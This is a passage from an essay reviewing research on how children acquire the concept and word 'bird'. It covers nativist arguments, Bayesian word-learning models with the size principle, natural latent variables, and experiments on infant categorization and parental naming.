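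That gives the question "How much of the concept is built in?" a numerical answer in principle, but nobody has calculated a realistic one for BIRD. The measure also combines what a child was born with and what the child has learned since, so it would measure innateness only in a newborn. It can be negative if a learner's existing ideas make the concept harder to learn. Rule and Piantadosi suggest relativity as an example, and bats might be a mild one for a child who is convinced that flying animals belong together.

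A Fodorian will say that this changes the subject. Fodor's question was whether the learner can frame the hypothesis, and a child who needs ten more bits can already frame it. The missing bits might also come from triggering, which isn't learning. Rule and Piantadosi reply that the standard mathematical theory of learning from evidence describes how a learner gains those bits. As evidence makes a hypothesis more probable, the learner needs less further information to select it. If they are right, the change of belief that Fodor dismissed as "mere" is a way of acquiring concepts. That seems a reasonable way to talk about acquiring concepts, and the interesting disagreement is then about which particular biases children start with, which experiments can investigate.

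### A place in the brain for living things

Laurence and Margolis defend a more moderate nativism than Fodor's. They deny that the concept PASTA is innate, but think people probably have innate concepts or special-purpose learning systems for things like food, predators and biological kinds. In their view, nativists and empiricists disagree about how people learn. Empiricists think a few general-purpose systems account for nearly all learning, while nativists think there are also many specialised ones.

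Those who think the category of living things is built in draw their strongest evidence from Adam, a boy who suffered brain damage when he was one day old. When Martha Farah and Carol Rabinowitz tested him at 16, he answered questions about living things no better than chance, even though other parts of his brain had had 16 years to take over. He did normally or nearly so on questions about nonliving things. In 2003 they concluded that the human genome specifies both the distinction between living and nonliving things and where the brain stores knowledge about living things.

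Adam did not know the non-visual facts about animals, which counts against the main alternative, that the brain organises knowledge by type of information. On that view, knowledge of animals depends heavily on what they look like, whereas knowledge of tools depends more on what they are for. Damage to visual knowledge would therefore affect knowledge of animals most, but Adam should still have known the non-visual facts about them.

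I don't find this decisive, partly because Adam is only one person. Farah, Rabinowitz and colleagues report in *Early Commitment of Neural Substrates for Face Recognition* that he could not recognise faces either. His recognition of objects was good but not perfect, and a child who has trouble telling a duck from a goose may also have trouble learning which facts apply to each, including what it eats. Laurence and Margolis point out that a different boy, who lost his entire left hemisphere at two and a half, recovered nearly normal language in the matching areas of the right. Adam had damage on both sides, so he may have had no matching area that could take over.

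People blind from birth offer another test, since they have never seen an animal. Bradford Mahon and colleagues had people in a brain scanner listen to the names of animals and artefacts and judge their sizes. Laurence and Margolis report that the visual cortex showed the same division between animals and artefacts in people blind from birth as in sighted people. However, Science News' *Brain doesn’t sort by visual cues alone* reports that the study had three blind participants, and Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies had failed to find brain areas specialised for living things in people born blind. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* adds that theories based on sensory and motor experience can also explain why some patients lose knowledge of one category, and that these theories correctly predict which brain areas are involved.

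Even if the nativists are right about Adam, the innate distinction is between living and nonliving things, which would put robins in the same group as dogs. It might give a child a place to store knowledge about birds as a kind, but it would not supply the category "bird" or determine whether penguins belong in it.

### Readiness to learn

An innate system can exist mainly to learn. The indigo bunting, a North American songbird, navigates by the stars, but it has to learn where north is by watching the night sky. A bunting that grows up in a planetarium with the wrong star map can remain disoriented for life, and one that never sees the stars doesn't learn to navigate by them. Its brain seems to be prepared to learn this particular thing without having the answer built in.

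Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, looks for three signs that something is innate: it would have helped our ancestors, it develops in people everywhere, and it appears early, with little chance to learn it. Interest in whether an animal is dangerous would have helped, because learning this from experience could be fatal. Clark Barrett and James Broesch tested this with children in Los Angeles and Shuar children in the Ecuadorian Amazon. They showed the children pictures of unfamiliar animals and told them what each was called, what it ate and whether it was dangerous. A week later, the children remembered whether an animal was dangerous better than they remembered its name or diet.

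The result held in two very different places, which supports the idea that children are born ready to remember which animals are dangerous. But these children were not infants, and they may remember danger because adults have already taught them to take warnings seriously. If the readiness is innate, it is a readiness to learn from other people, and it has no effect until someone tells the child which animals bite.

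Deaf children who grow up without a language show what children can do when others tell them little. Some have hearing parents who don't sign, and they invent their own system of gestures, known as home sign. Susan Goldin-Meadow, Susan Gelman and Carolyn Mylander studied such children in the United States and China and found that they produced generics, which are statements about a kind rather than an individual, such as "birds fly". They did so about as often as hearing children in the same cultures and, like hearing children and adults, produced more generics about animals than about artefacts.

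So children don't need to hear sentences like "birds fly" to think about birds in general. This is good evidence that the habit of thinking this way doesn't depend on learning a language from others, but weaker evidence that it is innate, because the home signers had spent several years watching animals and people. Perhaps animals of one kind have more in common than chairs do, and children notice. The habit also doesn't tell a child what is true of birds. A home signer can see that they fly, but would have more difficulty discovering that they have hollow bones.

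### Young vervets and eagles

Carruthers warns against assuming that whatever is innate is fixed. Bitter tastes are innately unpleasant, but people learn to enjoy them. An innate system may begin with a rough setting that experience refines, as in the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney studied in Kenya.

Vervets have different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Adults give the eagle call mostly to the few large eagles that hunt monkeys. Infants also give it to many other things in the air, including pigeons and even falling leaves, but seldom to animals on the ground. They behave as if they started with a broad category, roughly "things in the air", and then narrowed it. In Rule and Piantadosi's terms, the infant needs some information from the environment, but much less than it would if the call could apply to any set of things.

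The infants seem to start with a connection between a kind of event, a call and perhaps a feeling of alarm. This is not an innate concept of a bird, because it extends to falling leaves, and the adult category leaves out nearly all birds. Human infants could have similarly modest biases, towards faces or things that move by themselves, that make BIRD easier to learn without containing it.

Adult vervets could help infants narrow the category. When an infant calls at a real eagle, adults often look up and call too, but they tend not to join in over a pigeon, and the infant could use this difference as feedback. Adults also call after another adult has spotted an eagle, so joining in doesn't show that they mean to teach. An infant could also narrow the category without adults, by getting used to pigeons that never attack. It is hard to separate these possibilities by watching wild monkeys.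 There is better evidence that adults matter for how young vervets respond to the call, since those that look at an adult first are more likely to respond correctly.

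## Why are a few examples enough to learn the word "bird"?

Young vervets may need adults to help them narrow down the eagle call, and children certainly need other people to supply their words. But children need surprisingly little help. As Xu and Tenenbaum point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), even two- and three-year-olds can often work out roughly what a word covers from a few examples, without anyone telling them what it doesn't cover.

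John Wentworth and David Lorell study how concepts in different minds can correspond. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, they argue that a child who learns a word from only a few examples must be choosing among very few possible meanings.

### Counting the possible meanings

Suppose that everything a child sees reaches her as a picture of $n$ bits, so that there are $2^n$ possible pictures. A word that applies to some pictures and not to others gives a yes or a no for each of them. The number of possible meanings is therefore

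$$2^{2^n}.$$

The number of possible meanings grows very fast with the size of the picture. A grid of three by three squares, each black or white, has 9 bits and 512 possible patterns, and there are $2^{512}$ ways to sort those patterns into a "yes" group and a "no" group. That number has 155 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a picture of a million bits. To single out one meaning, a child would need $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits of information, and each picture labeled "yes" or "no" provides at most one.

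Quine's puzzle about pointing already suggested that children must favour some meanings over others, and we can estimate how strongly by counting. Three yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most eight candidate meanings, because $2^3 = 8$. If a child learns "bird" from three such examples, she can't have been seriously considering many more than eight meanings to begin with.

A child might have an enormous number of candidate meanings for a word and still learn it quickly, as long as she thinks a few of them much likelier than the rest and the adults around her favour the same ones. Similarly, two people asked to name a flower may well both say "rose", though each knows dozens of others. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that children can attach words to only a tiny fraction of the things they could in principle distinguish, but this doesn't quite follow from how quickly they learn.

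A learner's prior for a meaning is the probability she gives it before hearing any examples. If that probability is $p$, she needs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information to settle on the meaning. If "birds" has a prior of one in eight, three bits are enough, whether the remaining seven-eighths is divided among seven rivals or seven billion. The objection is therefore that parent and child need similar priors, however many candidate meanings there are.

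This weaker conclusion also fits better with the odd categories people learn. "Game bird" covers pheasants and grouse but not sparrows, and hardly anyone would guess that from one pheasant. A child with a long list of candidate meanings and strong preferences among them would just need more examples to learn it, while a child with a short, fixed list might never learn it.

### First the category, then the word

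In either version, the child does most of the learning before anyone says the word. In the simplest case, this happens in two stages. First she watches pigeons, ducks and sparrows and forms a category, with no word for it. Later somebody says "bird", and she attaches the word to the category she already has. Only the second stage uses labelled examples, while the first can draw on the much larger set of everything she has seen.

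In *Lexical acquisition through category matching*, Pomiechowska and Gliga tested whether 12-month-olds can do this. They used pictures of coffee makers and staplers, which parents said their infants had never seen. One group of 18 infants saw eight coffee makers and then eight staplers, or the other way round. Another 18 saw the two kinds mixed together, which makes it harder to form separate categories. Each picture stayed on the screen for a second and a half, and nobody named the objects.

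Then the infants saw one new coffee maker and one new stapler, and a recorded voice named each six times, in sentences such as "Look at the toma!" In the test, the infants saw another coffee maker and another stapler side by side, both new to them. After two seconds of silence, the voice said one of the names. An infant who had learned only that "toma" was the name of one particular stapler would have no reason to look at a different stapler.

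| What the infants saw before the naming | Looking at the right kind before hearing the name | After hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| One kind, then the other | 51% | 60% |
| The two kinds mixed together | 52% | 49% |
| Neither kind | 49% | 50% |

Only the infants who had seen the two kinds separately extended the name to new objects, and 15 of those 18 looked more at the right object after hearing the name. The last row shows results for another 18 infants, tested in a second experiment. They may have learned the name of the particular stapler they had seen, since they looked at it 56% of the time when they heard its name, but they didn't extend the name to other staplers.

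Pomiechowska and Gliga also tested whether the names had led the infants to form the categories. They showed the same sequences to 36 more infants without naming the objects, then paired a new stapler or coffee maker with a garlic press. Infants who had seen the kinds separately looked at the garlic press 58% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had seen them mixed together. So the first group had formed a category without hearing names, while the second group showed no sign of having done so.

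This is good evidence that one-year-olds can form a category first and name it afterwards, but the effects are modest and the groups are small. The difference in total looking time between the infants in the first and last rows of the table fell just short of statistical significance, although it was clear when the researchers compared the infants' longest single looks. The categories were also easy to tell apart, since staplers look nothing like coffee makers, whereas a child learning "bird" has to learn that hummingbirds and swans are both birds. Althaus and Westermann found that names can change how infants group things, so the two stages need not always come in this order.

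The infants in the first two groups saw the same number of pictures of the same two kinds, and only the order differed. A child at a duck pond sees ducks in something like the helpful order, one after another.

### Would parent and child form the same category?

If a child forms the category herself, it has to match the one her parent means, or she will attach the word to the wrong thing. Two people can predict the world equally well and still divide it into different categories. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which two such people's categories must correspond.

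A latent variable is something that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what she does observe. Suppose she observes two things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable $\Lambda$ "natural" if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation: once she knows $\Lambda$, neither observation tells her anything more about the other,

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

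The second is redundancy, which means she can work out $\Lambda$ from either observation alone, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it in either of two distant parts of the container, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the molecules in one part from those in the other.

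Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's latent variable is natural, while Bob's only has to meet the first condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's variable then determines Alice's. Bob's variable must contain whatever the two observations have in common, because nothing else connects them. Each observation reveals Alice's variable, so her variable is part of what they have in common, and anyone who knows the value of Bob's can work out hers. If the conditions are only nearly true, Bob's variable still determines Alice's to within a small error.

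They also prove the converse. If Alice's variable mediates but isn't redundant, she has no such guarantee, because Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent variable.

"Duck" comes fairly close to being natural in this sense. Let $X_1$ be an animal's head and $X_2$ its front limb. Either is usually enough to recognise a duck, and once you know that the animal is a duck, its head doesn't tell you much more about its wing. (It tells you something, since a drake's green head goes with a drake's plumage.)

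"Bird" meets only the second condition. Feathers on either the head or the wing show that an animal is a bird, but even when you know that, a duck's head still predicts a duck's wing and not an owl's. The theorem still implies that if Bob's variable explains why duck heads go with duck wings, it must also determine whether the animal is a bird. Bob therefore has the information he needs to understand "bird", but he may never have grouped all birds into one category.

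In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell describe testing the idea on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers, with four measurements for each. Lorell ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points, and each run sorted the flowers into groups without any labels. In each run, the uncertainty about which group a flower belonged to was about 1.57 bits, roughly what three equally common groups would give. Knowing the flower's group in the other run reduced this to 0.22 bits. The two runs therefore formed nearly the same categories, and they matched more closely than the theory required, since it allowed up to 0.37 bits of uncertainty when predicting one run's groups from the other's and 0.44 bits in the opposite direction.

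If a child and her parent matched as well as this, one labelled flower from each group would be enough to teach her the names. But the test was easy. Both learners were runs of the same program on the same data, using the same four measurements, which people had chosen. The program also treats the measurements as independent within each group, so the first condition held by construction, whether or not it holds for real irises. The two runs also made slightly different predictions about new flowers, and Wentworth and Lorell say they don't yet know how to allow for that. They also say that clusters like these are far too simple to be the meanings of most everyday words.

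### Robins, birds or animals?

When a parent points to a robin and says "bird", the child has to work out which category the word names. Even if her categories match her parent's perfectly, she may already have categories for robins, birds and animals, and the robin belongs to all three.

Xu and Tenenbaum treat this as a problem of weighing evidence. The learner has a set of hypotheses about what the word covers. After seeing the examples $X$, she gives each hypothesis $h$ a new probability according to Bayes' rule,

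$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')},$$

where $P(h)$ is her prior and $P(X \mid h)$ is how probable these examples would be if $h$ were correct. Xu and Tenenbaum assume that the examples are a random sample of the things the word covers. If the word covers $|h|$ things, each of them has a chance of $1/|h|$ of being the next example, so for $n$ examples

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n,$$

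or zero if any of the examples lies outside $h$. They call this the size principle. Among the hypotheses that fit the examples, it favours the smaller ones, and it favours them more strongly with every example.

Suppose a child knows of 400 animals, including 100 birds, 20 of which are robins. She somewhat prefers middle-sized categories, so her priors are 0.1 for "robins", 0.7 for "birds" and 0.2 for "animals". Her father points to a robin and says "bird". Prior times likelihood is $0.1/20 = 0.005$ for robins, $0.7/100 = 0.007$ for birds and $0.2/400 = 0.0005$ for animals. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0125, gives the first row of this table. The other rows use the same calculation with the sizes cubed.

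| What her father calls "bird" | It means robins | It means birds | It means animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robin | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Three robins | 0.947 | 0.053 | 0.0002 |
| A robin, a duck and a hawk | 0 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

After one robin she leans towards the right meaning but is far from sure. The chance that she will call a duck a "bird" is the total probability of the meanings that include ducks, which is $0.56 + 0.04 = 0.60$. She becomes nearly certain after hearing a duck and a hawk called "birds" too. These examples rule out "robins" and count against "animals", because three random animals would probably not all be birds.

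Two more robins have the opposite effect. They fit all three meanings, so a learner who only ruled out impossible meanings would learn nothing from them. But if "bird" meant all birds, three robins in a row would be what Xu and Tenenbaum call a suspicious coincidence. The child therefore becomes nearly sure, wrongly, that "bird" means only robins, and a fourth robin would make her more sure.

The size principle also changes how much a child can learn from an example. If an animal happens to walk past, being told whether the word applies to it gives her at most one bit. But if her father is picking examples of the word, each bird he picks multiplies the odds that it means "birds" rather than "animals" by four, which is two bits.

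All this assumes random sampling. If the father names robins only because the garden is full of them, it is no coincidence that all three examples are robins. In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues describe a version of the model for such cases, called weak sampling, in which the likelihood stays at $1/|h|$ however many examples there are. The child's probabilities would then be the same after three robins as after one, at 0.40, 0.56 and 0.04.

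People seem to care where examples come from. In another study, Xu and Tenenbaum reported that learners generalised a word more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher chose the examples than when the examples came from someone who didn't know the word. Lewis and Frank repeated this in five experiments for *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* and found the same effect, though smaller.

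The priors matter as much as the examples. If the child gave every possible set of animals the same prior, the size principle would always favour the smallest set that fits, which contains only the examples she has seen. She would never apply the word to a new bird. Xu and Tenenbaum conclude that a learner must give most logically possible meanings a prior of zero or nearly zero to generalise at all. This is the counting argument's conclusion in the form that allows for a long list of candidates.

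In their own model, the candidate meanings came from adults' ratings of how similar pairs of objects were. A program joined the most similar objects into clusters, then joined those into larger ones. Each cluster was a hypothesis, with a higher prior if it stood out clearly from its surroundings. The model therefore explains how a learner chooses between categories that adults have already formed, but not how children come to group birds together.

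A few examples may also fail to settle the boundary of the category. Suppose the child also had a category of flying animals, which included bats but not penguins and was about as large as the category of birds. A robin, a duck and a hawk would fit both categories equally well, so they wouldn't help the child choose between them. A single penguin called "bird" would rule out the flying animals. The model deals with which things a word covers, and Xu and Tenenbaum accept that other parts of the word's meaning, such as how the concept fits into a child's theory of living things, may be harder to learn from a few examples.

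### What people do with three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum tested these predictions with made-up words. In the first experiment, 22 students helped a puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke a different language, to find the objects he wanted. The examples of a "fep" might be one Dalmatian, three Dalmatians, three kinds of dog, or a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig. The students then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs. There were similar sets of vegetables and vehicles.

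Two experiments with children followed, each with 36 three- and four-year-olds and with toys in place of photographs. In the first of these, the children's choices were noisy, partly because some of them were reluctant to pick more than a few toys. In the second, the experimenter held up ten toys in turn and asked whether each one was a fep. The table gives the results for the adults and for this second group of children, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles. (The animal examples stand for all three, and for the children a terrier replaced the Dalmatian.)

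| Examples of a "fep" | Adults: other dogs are feps | Adults: other animals are feps | Children: other dogs are feps | Children: other animals are feps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three kinds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Both groups were much less willing to extend "fep" to other breeds of dog after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one, as the size principle predicts. The experimenter named the single toy three times and each of the three toys once, so the children's result isn't just an effect of hearing the word more often. The result is also a problem for the theory that children simply associate words with features. In both cases, "fep" always occurs with the features of a dog and the features of a Dalmatian, so association alone gives no reason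 to prefer the narrower meaning after three examples.

After one example, adults applied the word to other dogs far more often than children did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people may acquire their preference for middle-level categories as they learn how words usually work. If so, a prior of 0.7 for "birds" is too high for a small child. With equal priors for robins, birds and animals, one robin would leave her 80% sure that the word meant robins and 16% sure that it meant birds. But a robin, a duck and a hawk would make her about 98% sure that it meant birds, so a child without the adult preference can still learn the word from a few varied examples.

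These experiments used familiar things, so a child who already knew "dog" or "animal" might have translated the new word into one of those. Xu and Tenenbaum think this is unlikely. They note that the three-year-olds behaved like the four-year-olds, though they probably knew fewer of the words, and that some categories, such as yellow trucks, have no everyday name.

### Does it matter if the examples come one at a time?

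Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, offered a different explanation for why people guess a narrow meaning when they hear a word used for three Dalmatians. When similar things are side by side, people compare them and notice the details they share, such as spots. On this view, the narrow guess comes from attention and memory and doesn't require reasoning about samples.

They repeated the experiment with 19 adults and got the same effect. People accepted other members of the middle-level category 48% of the time after one example and 11% after three. Next they showed another 20 adults the three examples one after another, for a second each, and the effect reversed. These adults accepted 31% after one example and 53% after three. A third group saw six similar examples one at a time. The size principle predicts that six should make people even more cautious, but they accepted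 52%, which was not reliably different from the 40% after one.

If Spencer and colleagues are right, the size principle may have little to do with how children learn "bird", since a child usually meets one robin today and another next week. But Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) found that people became more cautious after three examples whether they saw them one at a time or all together.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, found out why the results conflicted. They ran twelve experiments with 50 adults each, varying four details on which the earlier studies differed, and reproduced both Xu and Tenenbaum's effect and the reversal. The result depended most on whether people saw the single examples or the sets of three first, which neither theory was about. Xu and Tenenbaum had shown adults the single examples first, while Spencer and colleagues had shown people the sets of three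 first in their one-at-a-time experiments.

When the single examples came first, people in all six experiments were far more cautious after three examples than after one, by 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations. This held whether they saw the three together or one at a time. The effect disappeared or slightly reversed when the sets of three came first. Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has just seen three green peppers takes the next green pepper as a fourth example, so their guess about the "single" example is already narrow.

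Spencer and colleagues had considered the order and decided that it didn't matter. They ran two extra experiments with the sets of three first and all three examples in view at once. The figures for one example and three were 25% and 17% in one experiment and 16% and 11% in the other, much closer than the 48% and 11% in their first experiment. These results fit Lewis and Frank's explanation better than Spencer and colleagues' own. Neither side explains well why the effect reverses when the sets of three come first and people see the examples one at a time. Lewis and Frank only guess that this version is more confusing and makes people less sure of a narrow meaning.

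Jenkins and colleagues, including two of the four researchers behind the 2011 experiments, built a computer model of interacting groups of neurons that reproduces both the original effect and the reversal. It fitted the 2011 data better than the Bayesian model, even when they let the Bayesian model switch to weak sampling. But in those data the examples that came one at a time also came first, so a model can fit the data well while giving the wrong reason for the reversal.

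All these later experiments tested adults, so the evidence for children still comes mainly from Xu and Tenenbaum's two experiments. The order of the trials can't explain those results, because each child saw only single examples or only sets of three. But the three toys stayed in view together, so a child who sees three robins on three different days might not draw the same conclusion.

In *Word learning as category formation*, Caplan (2025) reanalyses earlier data and argues that the number and timing of examples matter independently. He also doubts that learners compare a list of ready-made meanings. In his model, the learner builds a provisional meaning from some features noticed in the first example, and revises it only when later examples don't fit well enough. Like people, the model generalises more narrowly after several similar examples, but it does so without calculating the probability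 of every hypothesis.

If children learn like this, they never have to search through the $2^{2^n}$ possible meanings, or even a shortlist. But a child who hears "bird" would still need some reason to notice the robin's feathers and not the fence it is sitting on.

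## What do parents add when they talk about birds?

The word "bird" may help a child notice a robin's feathers rather than the fence it is sitting on. If a father calls a robin, a duck and a wren "bird", his child might look for what the three have in common. Althaus and Westermann report that Waxman and Markow described words as "invitations to form categories". If that is right, parents help children group birds as well as name them.

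Infants can group cats, dogs and coffee makers without hearing them named, but a word might make a grouping easier to form or change what goes into it.

### Speech, tones and lemur calls

Ferry, Hespos and Waxman (2010), in *Categorization in 3- and 4-month-old infants*, used the looking test with dinosaurs and fish on 46 infants too young to know any names. With each of the eight drawings, some infants heard a phrase such as "Look at the toma!" and others heard a series of tones. Only the infants who had heard phrases then told a new dinosaur from a new fish.

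In *Nonhuman primate vocalizations support categorization in very young human infants*, the same team, Ferry, Hespos and Waxman, then replaced the phrases with the calls of blue-eyed black lemurs. The calls also helped the infants categorize. Woodruff Carr, Perszyk and Waxman (2021) tried the song of a zebra finch in *Birdsong fails to support object categorization in human infants*. Those infants spent 49% of their looking time on the new kind of animal, which is no preference. The table shows how infants from English-speaking families have responded to each sound.

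| Sound during the drawings | Infants | Signs of grouping |
|---|---|---|
| English speech | 22 | Yes |
| German speech | 31 | Yes |
| Cantonese speech | 38 | No |
| English speech played backwards | 24 | No |
| Tones | 24 | No |
| Lemur calls | 24 | Yes |
| Zebra finch song | 23 | No |

German has a rhythm like English, and Cantonese doesn't, so the infants' experience of their own language seems to matter. But experience can't explain the effect of lemur calls, because hardly any three-month-old has heard one. Woodruff Carr and colleagues suggest that infants start out ready to link the voices of people and other primates to grouping, and that for human voices this link soon narrows to languages like their own.

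In the speech and lemur groups, the younger infants looked longer at the familiar kind of animal and the older ones looked longer at the new kind. The researchers count both as signs of grouping. Such a shift with age is common in looking experiments, but counting either preference makes it easier for infants to pass a test by chance.

### What infants do in silence

No group in the table saw the drawings in silence, so we can't tell whether speech helped or tones interfered. Vladimir Sloutsky and his colleagues think tones interfere. According to their "auditory overshadowing" hypothesis, infants take in less of a picture when they hear an unfamiliar sound, and speech interferes less because it is familiar.

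In *The sound of silence*, Chan, Shaw and Westermann (2023) showed 17 six-month-olds the dinosaurs and fish without any sound, and the infants still grouped the animals. The researchers played beeps to another 17 infants before the pictures began, according to *The sound of silence* from LuCiD, a British research centre on children's language. Once the beeps were familiar, they no longer stopped infants from grouping the animals shown with them.

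This removes much of the support for the claim that names help infants of this age to group things. It doesn't settle what happens at three months, because Chan and colleagues tested older infants. It also doesn't explain why lemur calls, which are as strange to an infant as backward speech, did not have the same effect. Ferguson and Waxman raise this objection in *Linking language and categorization in infancy* and add another, based on Waxman and Markow's experiment with infants who were about to say their first words. Some heard "This is a blick!" with each picture, and others heard "Look what's here!" The phrases are equally familiar, but only the infants who heard the new noun formed the category.

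*Labels Direct Infants' Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning* reports a different result for 12-month-olds. They formed a new category when they heard spoken phrases, with or without a name, but not in silence or with sounds that weren't speech. This counts against Sloutsky's view that speech only disrupts infants less than other sounds do, because they should then have done best in silence. It also counts against Ferguson and Waxman, who think that by this age only nouns help infants form categories.

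Where the infants looked is more informative than whether they passed. Those who heard a name looked from the start at the part of the object that varied least between examples, while those who heard a phrase without a name came to prefer that part only later. *Categorization in infancy* describes a similar difference among infants who formed the category with or without names. They attended to what stayed the same when they heard names and to what varied when they didn't. A name may therefore help the child at the fence notice what robins, ducks and wrens share.

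### Names that split a group, and names that make one

The best evidence that names can change which categories infants form, and not only help them form categories, comes from Althaus and Westermann, because they did include a silent group. They showed ten-month-olds eight drawings from a series in which one made-up animal gradually turned into another. Infants who saw the drawings in silence put them all in one category, as did infants who heard the same name with all eight. Infants who heard "geepee" for one half of the series and "boota" for the other formed two categories. When a bell and a xylophone replaced the two names, infants again seemed to form one category, though the evidence for that was weaker.

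Althaus and Westermann inferred this from which animals seemed familiar to the infants afterwards. Infants who had seen the drawings in silence looked at a new animal 60% of the time when it appeared next to the average of all eight drawings, so the average must have seemed familiar. Infants who had heard two names looked at the new animal only 52% of the time in that comparison, but 64% of the time when it appeared next to the average of one half of the series. The average of each half now seemed familiar. To split the series, these infants had to notice finer details than infants did in silence, and names that were merely less disruptive than other sounds couldn't have caused that. However, no group showed a preference when the overall average appeared beside the average of one half, which the researchers had expected to be the most sensitive comparison.

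A parent who calls some birds "duck" and others "goose" might likewise help a baby tell apart two birds that look similar. Names also affect what babies remember. In *A principled link between object naming and representation is available to infants*, LaTourrette, Chan and Waxman (2023) report that infants who hear one name for several objects remember what the objects share but lose the details of each, while infants who hear a different name for each object remember the details but lose what the objects share. They found both effects at 12 months and signs of this link between naming and memory at seven months.

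Names can also group things that don't look alike, which would be useful for a category that includes both hummingbirds and ostriches. Pomiechowska, Takács and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of label-induced categories*, taught nine-month-olds names for four unfamiliar objects with no visual features in common. Three of the objects had one name and the fourth had another. The infants then looked at pictures of the objects while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. Each object appeared a quarter of the time, but the infants' brains responded more strongly to the fourth, as brains do to something rare. It was rare only in comparison with the other three combined, so the infants had apparently grouped those three together. Because the three didn't look alike, the infants must have stored some other mark of membership, perhaps the name.

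Not every study finds these effects clearly. *Mixed results testing categorization in infants using a preferential-looking paradigm on Zoom* (Shivaram, Youkhanna and Hespos, 2023) found that names helped infants of 10 to 12 months but not six-month-olds, though testing over a video call may not suit younger infants. In *Words and arbitrary actions in early object categorization* (Bothe, Trouillet and colleagues, 2024), 90 infants of about 11 months watched videos of soft toys. One group heard a name for the toys, another saw a hand turn them over or around, and a third got both. The researchers calculated how many times more probable the results were if infants preferred the new kind of toy than if they had no preference. The ratio was 1.1 for the name, which is no evidence either way. It was 0.28 for the action and 0.20 for both together, which favours no preference. A different analysis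 of the same data did find a preference after infants heard the name, so Bothe and colleagues call their evidence for an advantage of words weak.

Northwestern University's *Infants can use a few labeled examples to spark the acquisition* points out that most of what infants see goes unnamed, however determined their caregivers are. Infants therefore have to learn categories such as "bird" with only a few named examples.

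If children adjust their groupings to match names, names could also help to explain why a child's concept ends up so close to her neighbours'. Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Mind Melds*, tested this by having students match curvy shapes from two families that were easy to tell apart. One group heard "talp" or "gek" as they matched the shapes, and another heard white noise. Both groups matched them correctly 98% of the time. The students then arranged 20 shapes by similarity, and their arrangements were more alike among those who had heard the names. The students never spoke to each other, and the names gave them no information that they couldn't see in the shapes. These were adults who already knew what names are for, so the result only suggests what might happen between parent and child.

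### Correcting a toddler

Once children talk, parents can hear their mistakes about where a category ends, as when a two-year-old calls a goose "duck" or a bat "bird". Mervis and Mervis (1988), in *Role of adult input in young children's category evolution*, followed mothers and toddlers over time to see what reduced such overextensions. Demonstrating what makes the thing a member of its adult category helped more than correcting the child or using the right word unprompted.

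Mothers who demonstrate a lot may also differ in other ways, so the next step was an experiment. In a companion paper with the same title, Banigan and Mervis (1988) taught 56 two-year-olds new names for objects the children had been calling something else. They tried four ways of teaching the names, then tested whether the children understood and used them.

| What the adult did | Result |
|---|---|
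| Gave the name, showed the important attributes and described them | Worked best |
| Gave the name and showed the attributes | Worked next best |
| Gave the name and described the attributes | Did not work |
| Gave the name only | Did not work |

If a child calls a round candle "ball", saying "that's a candle" won't do much to correct the mistake, even if the parent adds that candles burn. Lighting the candle while saying so might help. In the counting argument about pointing, a correction removed half of the remaining meanings, but it seems a purely spoken correction may remove hardly any for a real two-year-old.

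This may be partly because the two-year-olds did not yet assume that a thing has only one name at the basic level. Older children and adults tend to assume this, so for them, if it's a goose, it isn't a duck. A child who doesn't assume it can accept "goose" as another name for the bird in front of her and still call it "duck" as well.

The demonstrations had to be relevant to the category. Turning a soft toy upside down has nothing to do with what kind of toy it is, which may be why combining an action with a name helped the infants in Bothe and colleagues' experiment so little. Animals are difficult to teach this way. A parent at a pond can point out a duck's webbed feet, but can't do much with a bat to show that it feeds its young on milk. Children may not learn the boundary of "bird" until they can learn it from words alone.

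Parents sometimes name things by the child's categories instead of the adult ones. In 1982 Carolyn and Cynthia Mervis reported that mothers of 13-month-olds often did this, for example by calling a leopard a "kitty cat". This may help the child talk about leopards now, but the child may have to unlearn the name later.

### Two bats and a bird

By age three or four, a name alone changes which animals children group together. Gelman, Coley and colleagues (1998), in *Beyond Labeling*, made picture books with four pictures on each page. One page showed two bats, a bird, and something associated with bats. On nearly half of the 18 pages, adults judged the odd one out, such as the bird, to be almost as similar to the matching pair as the pair were to each other.

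The researchers pointed to one bat and asked 32 children, aged about three and a half to four and a half, to choose among the other three pictures. They asked half of the children "Which one goes best with this one?" and the other half which one had "the same kinds of stuff inside". Another 25 children answered the same questions after an experimenter named all four pictures. The table gives the average number of pages, out of 18, on which children made each choice.

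| Choice | Without names | After hearing the names |
|---|---|---|
| Same category (the other bat) | 9.3 | 13.1 |
| Different category (the bird) | 6.9 | 4.0 |
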